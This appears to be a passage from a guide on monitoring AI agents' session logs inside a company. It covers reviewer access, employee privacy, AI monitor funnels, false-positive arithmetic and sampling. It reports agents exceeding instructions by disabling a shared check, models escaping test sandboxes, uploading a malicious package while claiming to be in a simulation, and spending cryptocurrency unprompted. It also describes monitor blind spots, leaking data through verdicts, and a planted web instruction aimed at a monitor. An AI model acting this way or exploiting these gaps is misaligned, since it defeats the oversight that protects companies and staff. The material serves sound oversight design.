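| Monitor | Every session in full | Write a score and a category to the review queue | Export text, send messages or use other tools |

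Managers and the personnel department have no row because they have no rights over the records.

The session's owner knows best what she allowed, but she can't be the only reviewer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. Ruth also believed the import had gone well because the agent had told her so.

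A reviewer from Ruth's team would understand the code quickly, but would also recognise her and know Gareth. The company therefore uses same-team reviewers only in the restricted team, where the secret matters more.

Limits on the administrator are hard to enforce because whoever runs a database can usually read it. The company can encrypt the records and have another department hold the keys, so that the administrator can move and delete files but not open them.

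A web page that an agent opened could contain instructions for any model that later reads the record. A monitor with an e-mail tool might follow them and send the text to an outsider, so the monitor should run without a network connection and fill in a fixed form.

### Opening a record

Suppose the monitor flags Ruth's session because the agent disabled a shared check. A central reviewer asks to open it and cites the flag. The system grants access to that one record for eight hours. Because this need-to-know access expires, old permissions don't pile up as people change jobs. Anthropic applies the same principle to more valuable assets. It has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

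One approval is enough for a flagged session. If the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary sessions, reviewers would open 470 a week, and a second approver would soon sign off without looking. Two people should have to approve access to an unflagged session, the sealed archive or restricted steps. But they approve only the access, not what is done with it. Anthropic found in 2025 that most users of its coding agent let it change code without asking them, even when it had elevated permissions under two-person control.

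The reviewer reads the text in a virtual reading room, a window on a company server that blocks copying, printing and downloading. It can't stop someone from photographing the screen, so the Osprey steps may justify a physical room where phones are banned. US patent lawsuits use similar rooms, where one side's experts read the other side's source code on a computer with no network connection and leave with only a few printed pages.

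Staff need a faster route to the logs in an emergency. Hospitals let a doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission, then check the reason afterwards, which is known as "breaking the glass". If the database password in Ruth's log turned up in an attack at three in the morning, a security engineer would type a reason and get access for an hour, and the system would alert a second person. Someone outside the security team would review the access on the next working day. If staff use the emergency route every week, the ordinary route is probably too slow.

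An access log records every opening, search and refused request, including who read what, when and why. The data-protection officer checks a sample each month, and Ruth can see that a reviewer opened her session. After its mouse-tracking data was exposed, Meta said it had no indication of improper access. The reliability of such a statement depends on the company's log of who opened the files.

### Trade-secret law and restricted access

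The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives the company a legal reason to limit who can read the logs. Information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret". EU law has a similar test. If an Osprey engineer took the training method to a rival and the company sued, the rival's lawyers would ask who else could have read it. Their defence would be stronger if every engineer could search a log containing a copy. Expiring permissions and an access log would help the company show that it had taken reasonable measures.

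However, the law doesn't require a company to keep the number of readers as small as possible. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had kept its drawings in a vault and had staff sign for them, but it had let suppliers hold on to copies. A trial judge found these precautions inadequate and dismissed the case. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that owners don't have to take every possible precaution, because precautions cost money and slow work down. Showing the method to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement does not forfeit the secret. Lawyers who want Osprey's logs closed to all safety staff are asking for more than the statute requires.

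### Covering the restricted team

The simplest option is to exempt Osprey from monitoring. Nobody new would learn its method, and the company wouldn't have to clear reviewers. But 3,000 sessions a week, 6% of the total, would go unmonitored, and these are likely to involve the company's newest models and most sensitive systems. Any misbehaviour rate the company calculated would cover only the other teams. The gap is also easy to predict, and Anthropic has conceded that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle work out which use is unmonitored.

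A cleared reviewer inside the team closes most of the gap with little work. If the monitor flagged 1% of the team's sessions, the reviewer would have 30 to read each week, which would take about five hours at ten minutes each. This person already knows the secret and can tell an odd experiment from a sabotaged one. But the reviewer works beside the people whose sessions they read, and may hesitate to report a problem that would delay the March launch. The head of safety should therefore set the reviewer's pay and appraisal for this work, and safety staff should sometimes plant a fake incident to see whether the reviewer reports it.

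A third answer is to run the monitor inside the team's own systems and let it send out only a verdict. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a comparable service for customers. Anthropic's software flags possible misuse while the prompts and responses stay in the customer's cloud storage, and the customer investigates the alerts.

Even bare verdicts can leak a secret if something tampers with the monitor. Four categories and three levels of severity give 12 possible verdicts, so each verdict can carry about 3.6 bits. Over 3,000 sessions a week, that comes to about 1.3 kilobytes, enough for a short list of training settings. Sending out only the 30 or so flagged verdicts, in random order and without session codes, reduces the capacity to a few bytes.

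The monitor's verdict alone doesn't settle whether the agent did anything wrong, so someone with clearance still has to read the session. The example company should therefore use both the monitor and the inside reviewer. Central safety staff would receive the verdicts and the reviewer's conclusions on a fixed form, and would follow up on any flag still open after five working days. If they disputed a conclusion, one of them would get clearance to read that session in the reading room.

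### Unmasking an employee

Reviewers see a code in place of the account name, and the legal department holds the key. Unmasking means using that key to identify the person. The word comes from US intelligence reports, which conceal Americans' names unless an official gives a reason for needing one.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Who decides | Who learns the name | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
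| The record leaves unclear what the user had allowed | The reviewer's written question | Nobody unmasks, and the system forwards the question | Nobody | The employee, who answers under the code |
| An exposed password or a hijacked account | The exposed password or a security alert | The security lead on duty, with a check the next working day | The security team, which sees the account and the affected steps | The employee, at once |
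| Signs of a serious offence by a person | Two reviewers agree, separately, that the person intended the act | The legal department | The legal department's investigators | The employee, unless the law forbids it |
| A demand from a court or regulator | A valid written order | The legal department | The court or regulator | The employee, unless the law forbids it |

The forwarded question should settle most cases. The reviewer asks, "Did you want the check off for every job?" and Ruth answers without either of them learning who the other is. Her answer could clear her by confirming that the agent went beyond her instruction.

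A code doesn't hide Ruth's identity if the reviewer recognises her from Thursday's demonstration. The reviewer should then stop reading, record the reason and pass the session to someone else. Ruth's director isn't told in any of the four situations. If an investigation leads to disciplinary action, the legal department opens a separate case with its own evidence and gives Ruth a chance to reply. Every quarter, the company tells the works council how many unmaskings and emergency openings there were, and why.

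## Having an AI model read the logs first

The example company's reviewers need to choose which of the week's 50,000 sessions to open. The monitor scores every session, and those above a threshold go to the reviewers, who otherwise open only a small random sample.

Ruth's instruction concerned one job, but the agent's tool call switched off Gareth's check for everybody. The monitor compares the two and records a high score with the category "exceeded instructions". A reviewer opens the session the next morning. The same evening as Ruth's session, other engineers complained about colleagues to agents that did nothing wrong. The monitor reads those sessions too, but it scores them low and no colleague sees them. Companies can therefore present the funnel as a privacy protection as well as a way to save time.

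### Funnels that companies have described

In an early example from Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, staff generated about 15,000 trajectories in one new model's first week of internal use. An older model read more than 95% of them, and people read about 50, or one in 300.

Earlier models revealed hidden aims more easily. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a harmless task and a secret harmful one, which it had to complete without being caught. Whenever the model reasoned at length before acting, it mentioned the secret task. In the same report, Anthropic warned that near-future models might be able to undermine many of its safeguards.

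The monitoring has since spread beyond coding. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has an appendix on the automatic monitoring of Claude Code. The equivalent appendix in the August 2026 *Risk Report* also covers training and test runs, and it distinguishes monitoring actions after they happen from controls that block them beforehand.

The largest multi-stage review with published figures was a one-time search by Anthropic. After finding the fourth break-in from its cybersecurity tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan for traces such as web addresses selected 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52, which Claude then read. People would have needed about 740 working years to read them at ten minutes each. The search found the same four incidents again. A session in which an agent did more than Ruth allowed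 has no such trace to search for, so a weekly monitor has to read the full text.

OpenAI runs its funnel continuously. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, the company sets out four layers.

| Layer | What does the reading | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
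| 1 | A reviewer model | The recent conversation, the chain of thought and the tool calls |
| 2 | An investigating agent, which can also run code in isolation | The agent's whole history |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records |

The probes pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of everything else. Internal sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). The reviewer model checks a session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, so a monitor may read parts of a day-long session dozens of times before any person sees it.

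OpenAI also splits the investigating agents by purpose. Some look for security incidents that need someone to intervene, and others look for behaviour that researchers may want to study. This matters to staff because the second group can draw attention to a session in which nothing went wrong. The example company's purpose statement covers only incidents, so its monitor's form could not include "interesting" as a category.

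### Why most flagged sessions are innocent

Suppose 5 of the example company's 50,000 weekly trajectories are real incidents. The monitor catches 70% of real incidents and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one in every thousand harmless trajectories.

- Real incidents flagged: 5 × 0.70 = 3.5
- Harmless sessions flagged: 49,995 × 0.001 ≈ 50

The reviewers receive about 53 sessions, of which 3 or 4 contain real incidents. They open about 50 innocent sessions and never see one or two other incidents.

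A monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand is therefore right about one flag in fifteen. The reason is that harmless sessions outnumber incidents by about 10,000 to one. If *p* is the share of sessions that contain an incident, *c* the share of incidents the monitor catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are real is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

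With *p* = 0.0001, *c* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.001, 6.5% of the monitor's flags would be real incidents. If there were 50 incidents a week instead of 5, about 41% would be.

The number of flags is a poor measure of the number of incidents. A week with no incidents would produce about 50 flags, and a week with five would produce about 53. Chance alone moves the total by about seven in either direction, so a manager who saw it rise from 50 to 55 could not conclude anything about the models.

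The company can move the threshold. The strict and loose rates below are illustrative, and the hours assume ten minutes per session.

| Threshold | Incidents caught | False-positive rate | Real incidents flagged | Innocent sessions opened | Incidents missed | Reviewers' hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.01% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 70% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 9 |
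| Loose | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 84 |

When the company moves from the strict threshold to the middle one, reviewers open 30 more innocent sessions for each extra incident they catch. Moving from middle to loose raises that number to 450 and requires the company to hire two full-time reviewers. There is no formula for how many innocent sessions are worth opening to catch one incident. Catching a wrongly disabled check might not justify opening 450, but catching an agent copying a model's weights out of the company probably would. The company could set a loose threshold for the few categories where damage would be irreversible and a stricter one for the rest. A looser threshold helps safety staff but exposes more of other employees' innocent sessions to review, so the company should tell the works council about any change before it takes effect.

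A second model can also reread the flagged sessions with more context, as OpenAI's investigating agents do. Suppose it discards 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real incidents. The reviewers then open about 13 sessions a week, about 3 of them real incidents. That is 40 fewer innocent sessions, but the share of incidents that reaches the reviewers falls from 70% to 63%.

#### Why test results look better

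Monitors usually score better in tests because test sets contain many more incidents than an ordinary week. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) tested AI judges on ChatGPT conversations and on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Problem cases made up a larger share of the test than of normal use. This is a sensible way to compare judges, but it gives little indication of how many of their flags would be right in practice. On a test with 100 incidents and 100 harmless sessions, the example company's monitor would flag 70 of the incidents and almost none of the harmless sessions, so nearly every flag would be right.

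The company can measure the false-positive rate in ordinary use, because reviewers open the flagged sessions and see which are harmless. It can't see the incidents the monitor missed, so the 70% detection rate has to come mostly from planted incidents. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted incidents resemble real ones.

### Fewer human readers, more machine reading

The monitor protects privacy well when measured by how many sessions people read. A reviewer who opened sessions at random would read about 10,000 for each incident found, compared with about 15 when using the monitor. In a company with 2,500 employees who each run 20 sessions a week, reviewers would open an average of one innocent session per employee per year. Most people would accept that more readily than having a team of 208 read every session.

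The AI monitor reads all the logs every week. Unlike a colleague or manager, it can't gossip about employees or remember what they wrote at appraisal time, but a person can later read whatever it writes down. Limits on its output therefore protect staff more than a promise that "only a machine" reads their words.

#### The store of scores

Scoring every session produces 2.6 million scores a year, in a table that anyone with access could sort by employee in seconds. Without the scores, a manager would have to read the transcripts to get the same information about an employee.

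The table would also be unfair to heavy users, as would any count of flags per employee. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the engineer who runs 40 agents a day can expect about ten false flags a year, while an employee who runs 20 sessions a week can expect about one.

The company could delete the scores of unflagged sessions after a week and keep only the number of sessions in each score band, which is enough to watch for changes in the monitor. If the company later lowered the threshold, it wouldn't need the old scores because the monitor could rescan the stored records. The score table would contain a record number instead of an account code.

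A monitor that explains its flags in words could also spread information that the access rules protect. To justify flagging Ruth's session, it might write that the user called a colleague useless and wanted the check skipped, or it might summarise the Osprey method. For ordinary teams, the form could instead give the number of the suspicious step, which the reviewer then opens in the reading room. The restricted team's form would omit even the step number, since every extra field can carry information out of the team.

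#### The monitor's instructions

Sheahan's study shows how easily a search for a model's faults can become a record about its user. Her AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and these were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The judges also found faults that users apparently had not noticed. The users' settings allowed OpenAI to use the conversations to improve its models.

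Mood would be a useful signal at the example company too. Ruth was plainly annoyed when she asked for the third time, and her agent had done something wrong. However, a stored mood score would show the company how each employee felt at work. The monitor could consider annoyance while reading, but its form should have no field for it. Two people should approve every change to the monitor's instructions, since one added sentence could turn it against employees, and the works council should have a copy of the instructions. The company could also publish them, as Anthropic did with the prompts for some of its classifiers in the 2025 pilot report.

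### How AI readers go wrong

An AI reader's summary can be wrong even when the funnel has picked the right session. The most detailed evidence comes from the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. They could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

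Those agents missed data, reported differences that did not exist, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Each fault would affect Ruth's case differently.

An AI monitor may skip the one step that matters in a record hundreds of steps long. The company can catch some of these failures with a simple check. The monitor can report on its form how many steps it read, and software can compare that number with the gateway's count.

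Invented differences do the most damage when someone asks for a comparison. Suppose the head of safety asks whether agents exceed their instructions more often in the restricted team than elsewhere. An AI reader may report a pattern where there is only noise, and its answer could embarrass the colleagues who ran the 3,000 sessions. Ordinary software should do the counting, the AI reader should only assign each session to a category, and a person should check some of those assignments. The AI reader may also confuse some categories. Wijk and colleagues found that their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two.

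Adopting the other agent's viewpoint is the worst of the three habits for employees. Ruth's agent reasoned that switching the check off for everybody would be quicker and that she wanted it skipped. An AI reader that accepts this reasoning may conclude that she authorised the change. The incident then drops out of the queue, or a reviewer receives a summary that blames Ruth. An AI reader with the same habit could also excuse the OpenAI model that spent cryptocurrency it had decided was "effectively abandoned". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gives its reviewer model the same context that the agent had when it acted. That context helps the reviewer judge what the agent knew, but it may also make the agent's excuses more persuasive.

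Developers could reduce the problem by having the monitor first read only Ruth's instructions and the tool calls. It would record what she had allowed, and only then read the agent's chain of thought. A human reviewer could follow the same order.

People also misread these records. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. At the example company, a reviewer can ask the session's owner about such a term, using her code to contact her, which should settle the question faster than another round of machine analysis.

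#### An older or a newer monitor

In 2025, Anthropic used an older model as the reader. A company knows more about the faults of a model it has used for longer, but an older model is less accurate. In Sheahan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than the earlier o3, and o3 was better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings. Using a stronger model as the judge helped more than giving a judge more reasoning time. Sheahan concluded that o1, about a year old at the time, had not been capable enough for the work.

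Current models are much stronger than GPT-5, but METR's experience in August 2026 shows that strength alone has not solved the problem for very long records. Thorough reading is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 per transcript, although part of that went on analysing the messages. Ordinary sessions are much shorter, but spending that much on each would cost the example company $15 million a week. The company could have an inexpensive older model read everything and a newer one reread the flagged sessions. A person would review any session that the two models classified differently.

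### What to publish about coverage and delay

Outsiders can't judge a log-filtering system by the number of alerts it produces. A GovAI study of how companies test their monitors found that, as far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about monitoring their internal agents after the fact, and that neither had published enough. Anthropic reported how often its monitor flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful behaviour, but not how many of them passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works if employees notice only obvious cases.

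GovAI recommends that companies publish five things. The table shows what they might look like for the example company, using figures based on the earlier arithmetic.

| What to publish | Example company |
|---|---|
| Share of activity the monitor reads, by type of use | 47,000 of 47,000 ordinary sessions and 3,000 of 3,000 restricted sessions |
| Share of planted incidents that reach a reviewer | 63 of 100 (the monitor flagged 70, and a second model discarded 7) |
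| Share of those that the reviewers escalate | 57 of 63 |
| Delay between an incident and its detection | 15 minutes to the flag, then 9 hours until a person opened the session |
| How closely planted incidents resemble real ones | Half copy earlier incidents, and safety staff invented the rest |

Publishing only the monitor's 70% would give readers too good an impression, because the company's reviewers act on 57% of planted incidents. At that rate, they would deal with fewer than three of the week's five real ones. Because the test used only 100 planted incidents, the true share reaching a reviewer could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 72%.

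The company should report coverage separately for each type of use because an average can hide a gap. If it exempted the Osprey team, for example, it could still truthfully claim to monitor 94% of sessions.

Searches and monitors have sometimes left out the activity that led to serious incidents. Anthropic's July search missed the fourth break-in because it left out a set of transcripts, an omission Anthropic discovered while collecting records to share with METR. Diario TI reported that OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. thezvi raised the same problem with Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring made serious misbehaviour unlikely to go unnoticed, but it had overlooked the open internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

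By late 2026, OpenAI had described its monitoring coverage more specifically than Anthropic had. It said it monitored all internal Codex traffic, as well as all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and tool-using environments for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For somewhat weaker models, it said it covered "most" work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, extends the claim to all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic said on 31 August that it covered "most" other internal use of its frontier agents, which leaves the remainder unknown.

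OpenAI has also published detection times. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face. The September figures are better evidence, because OpenAI built the new monitors after studying the July attack.

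The two parts of the delay need separate figures because they have different remedies. If Ruth's agent switches off the check shortly before midnight and the monitor flags it within 15 minutes, every import still runs unchecked until a reviewer arrives in the morning. Faster software would save at most 15 minutes, and only having someone on call at night could shorten the rest. Members of the US House of Representatives have also pressed Anthropic on the human part of monitoring. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they asked whether anyone noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

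Publishing a precise list of unmonitored uses would show a dishonest employee where nobody is looking, and future models may learn the list from public text. The example company could instead publish only the percentages and, until it closes each gap, tell only outside evaluators where that gap is.

Evaluators need more than the published account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They could assess Anthropic's argument about its monitoring, but they could not plant a test incident and measure how long it took to reach a person.

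## Choosing a sample for people to read

The example company assumed that its monitor catches 70% of incidents. To check that figure and find the incidents the monitor missed, somebody has to read sessions it scored as harmless.

Real monitors miss cases like Ruth's. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its monitors caught some but not all of the instances in which Claude clearly did something its user had not intended. The monitors caught about half of one set of synthetic attacks at a false-positive rate of around 0.1%. In September 2026, Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read the chain of thought, on its own break-ins. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this.

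Reading a random sample can also turn up kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant as a test, but only if the sample includes unflagged sessions. When Anthropic reviewed its contractors' unfiltered chats, staff read the 62 suspicious transcripts and, as The Next Web reported, another 30 chosen at random from deliberate tests. Claude Sonnet 5 had apparently already flagged those 30, so reading them could not reveal a harmful chat that the model had missed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise analysts to review a sample of whatever their scanner did not flag.

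### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every session has the same chance of selection. If the company draws 300 of its 50,000 weekly sessions, each has a 0.6% chance, and reading the 300 takes 50 hours at ten minutes each.

In a stratified sample, the company sorts the sessions into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. It can read a larger share of a group that is small but important. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental-health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations and still deserve a higher sampling rate.

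In a risk-weighted sample, which statisticians call importance sampling, riskier sessions are more likely to be selected. The software might set each session's chance in proportion to the monitor's score, so that a session scoring 0.4 is twice as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.2. To estimate a rate for the whole company, the software has to correct for the unequal chances. A session with a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts as 10 sessions, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000.

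Risk weighting saves a lot of reading when the scores are good. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimated the error rate of an image classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time. With 100 checked examples, combining strata with risk weights cut the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from simple random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, where the scores predicted errors poorly, risk weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

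The example company is closer to the breast-cancer case, because the monitor gives low scores to the sessions whose incidents it misses. A sample based on those scores would seldom include them. The company could instead base risk weights on facts that don't come from the monitor, such as whether the agent ran unattended or could change live systems, and give every session some chance of selection.

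Anthropic's automated monitoring shows that a company can misjudge which traffic is riskiest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists one monitor's sampling rates as 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that used tools, and 0.02% of the rest. According to the same commentary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

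### The rule of three

If reviewers read 300 random sessions and find no incidents, the incident rate could still be above zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that fits the result.

If a share *p* of all sessions contains an incident, one random session is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random sessions are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

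(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 1% or more of the logs had a problem, a random sample of 300 would include none of them at most one time in twenty. This is an example of the rule of three.

| Clean random reads | 95% upper bound | Incidents a week that the bound allows | Reading time |
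|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 5,000 hours |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule when their trials have found no cases of a particular side effect. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets the analyst choose the confidence level. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so if people read 300 logs and found no problems, the upper limit on the problem rate would be about 1.5%.

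Reading 300 random sessions a week will expose common failures but almost never rare ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, used AI judges on 8,600 real coding sessions. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, the agent had seriously weakened a review or monitoring step without permission, much as Ruth's agent did. At that rate, the example company would have 950 such sessions a week, and 300 random reads would have about a 0.3% chance of missing them all. The company assumes there are five incidents a week, of which the monitor misses one or two. If that is right, 300 random reads a week would turn up a missed incident about once in two years.

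Lowering the bound to 0.01% in a single week would take 125 full-time reviewers. The company could instead combine its weekly samples, but at 300 reads a week it would need almost two years to reach 30,000. By then it would have replaced its models several times, so the early samples would come from agents it no longer uses.

### The restricted team's 18 reads

The restricted team runs 6% of the sessions, so a simple random sample of 300 would include about 18 of theirs. If reviewers found no incidents in those 18, the exact upper bound on the team's incident rate would be about 15%, slightly lower than the rule of three gives for so small a sample. Finding none would therefore be consistent with about 460 incidents a week in the team's 3,000 sessions, even though the company as a whole could report a bound of 1%.

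Had the company exempted the team, there would be no bound at all, and every one of the 3,000 sessions could contain an incident.

A stratified sample gives the restricted team a larger share of the same 300 reads. Suppose the company draws 100 sessions from that team and 200 from everyone else, and reviewers find one incident in each group. They then weight each sampled session by the number of sessions it represents.

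| Group | Sessions | Reads | Weight | Incidents found | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted team | 3,000 | 100 | 3,000 ÷ 100 = 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Ordinary teams | 47,000 | 200 | 47,000 ÷ 200 = 235 | 1 | 235 |
| Whole company | 50,000 | 300 | | 2 | 265 |

The estimate is 265 incidents a week, or 0.53% of sessions. Dividing two incidents by 300 reads would give 0.67%, which is too high because the restricted team makes up a third of the sample and had the higher rate. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also used weights to correct an overall rate, because the sample for checking its AI judge deliberately over-represented rare categories.

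The estimate of 265 incidents a week is imprecise because it rests on two sessions. If reviewers had drawn a different ordinary session and found no incident in it, the estimate would have been 30. If they had found incidents in two ordinary sessions, it would have been 500. The 95% interval runs from roughly a dozen incidents a week to about 1,300. The company could fairly conclude that five a week was too low, but it couldn't tell whether the number was nearer 50 or 1,000.

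Stratifying also has a drawback when reviewers find no problems. The restricted team's bound would fall from 15% to 3%, but the bound for the ordinary teams would rise from about 1.1% to 1.5% because 82 of their reads would go to the restricted team.

### How often one employee may come up

Random sampling exposes far more innocent sessions to reviewers than false alarms do. A weekly random sample of 300 sessions adds up to 15,600 a year, or about six for each of the 2,500 employees. False alarms lead reviewers to open about one session per employee per year.

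Stratified sampling spreads those reads unevenly. The table assumes the restricted team has 150 members who each run 20 sessions a week, the same number as other employees.

| Employee | Sessions a week | Chance that each session comes up | Random reads a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of an ordinary team | 20 | 1 in 235 | 4 |
| Ordinary engineer who runs 40 agents a day | 200 | 1 in 235 | 44 |
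| Typical member of the restricted team | 20 | 1 in 30 | 35 |

Heavy users appear in the sample more often because they have more sessions in the pool. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what agents do, but an engineer who finds 44 entries for their sessions in the access log may well think that someone is watching them.

Sampling is harder for small teams because the number of reads that a bound requires barely falls as teams get smaller. A bound of 3% takes about 100 reads for a team with 3,000 sessions a week and about 85 for one with 300. If the smaller team has 15 people, reviewers would read more than a quarter of their agents' sessions and would soon recognise each person. The company should therefore not promise a separate bound for every team. It can combine small teams into one stratum, or add up a small team's reads over several months.

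A fixed limit is easier to explain to staff than a probability. Suppose the company allows at most two random reads per employee per quarter. This would barely affect sampling from ordinary teams, since 200 reads a week come to 2,600 a quarter and the limit allows 4,700 for their 2,350 members. For the restricted team's 150 members, it allows only 300 a quarter, or about 23 a week, where the company had wanted 100. If reviewers found no problems in a quarter, the team would still have an upper bound of 1% on its rate of problems, but that bound would cover the whole quarter and might not reveal a problem that began in the last week.

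The limit should apply only to random reads, since reviewers have to be able to open any flagged session. Software can keep the count under a code for each employee and delete it at the end of the quarter. Employees shouldn't learn about their random reads until then, because anyone who had already reached the limit of two would know that no more were coming, and so would an agent that could read the notice.

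### Sessions, people or single actions

A limit on sessions sampled per person distorts the estimate if the software skips employees who have reached it. Their remaining sessions could not be selected, and most of those sessions would belong to heavy users. The cleaner method is to draw people first and then one session from each.

| What the software draws | Who comes up most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
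| Sessions | Heavy users, in proportion to their use | Several reads can fall on one person |
| People, then one session each | Everyone equally | An incident in a heavy user's session gets a huge weight |
| Single actions | People whose agents run longest | One step seldom shows what the user had allowed |

If the software draws 200 of the 2,350 ordinary employees and one session from each, a session from an employee who had 20 that week gets a weight of 235, as before. A session from the engineer who had 200 gets a weight of 2,350, so an incident in it would add 2,350 to the company's estimate. Incidents do cluster by user. In Transluce's study, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break.

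Sampling single actions exposes much less of what an employee wrote than sampling whole transcripts. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes software that looks for actions that are common in one group of agents and unusual in the others, and shows those to a person first. On a test set where 1.1% of actions showed the target behaviour, the first example was the fourth action shown, compared with the 91st under random sampling. On three test sets, readers reached the first example after reading an amount of text equal to 2% to 5% of an average transcript.

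A targeted search like this suits a reviewer who wants examples quickly, but finding no problems this way doesn't put an upper limit on how often they occur. The search could also miss Ruth's session, because switching off a check is fairly common. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a few turns, for example five, before and after the moment of interest. That would probably include the user's instruction in a short session like Ruth's, but in a day-long run the instruction might be hundreds of steps earlier.

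### How samples go wrong

#### The team under review picks the records

The Osprey team might offer to choose 100 typical sessions so that reviewers don't have to read ones that are hard to follow. Reviewers could not calculate a weight or a bound from that sample, because nobody would know what chance the other 2,900 sessions had of being chosen.

Teams can also shape a sample by leaving records out. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as a normal step in preparing logs. That makes sense when measuring how well a model does on a test, but in a safety review, an incomplete run may be the one in which an agent deleted something. After the week ends, software should draw the sample from the gateway's full count and save the random seed, the number that lets an auditor repeat the draw. The two people who must approve opening unflagged sessions would approve the whole sample at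 once. If the team then withholds 10 of its 100 sessions as too sensitive, the company should report 10 unread sessions, which represent 300 in the full count, and shouldn't replace them with less sensitive ones.

#### A keyword search passes for a random sample

Suppose a search for words such as "bypass" and "disable" returns 2,000 of 50,000 sessions, and reviewers read 300 of those at random and find no incidents. Their upper bound of 1%, or about 20 incidents, applies only to the 2,000 sessions. It doesn't limit how many incidents the other 48,000 could contain.

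Keyword searches also miss much of what they are meant to find. Dubois and colleagues searched test logs for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that models phrased refusals in many other ways. A company that used a keyword search should publish the search terms next to the result.

#### Reviewers tire or disagree

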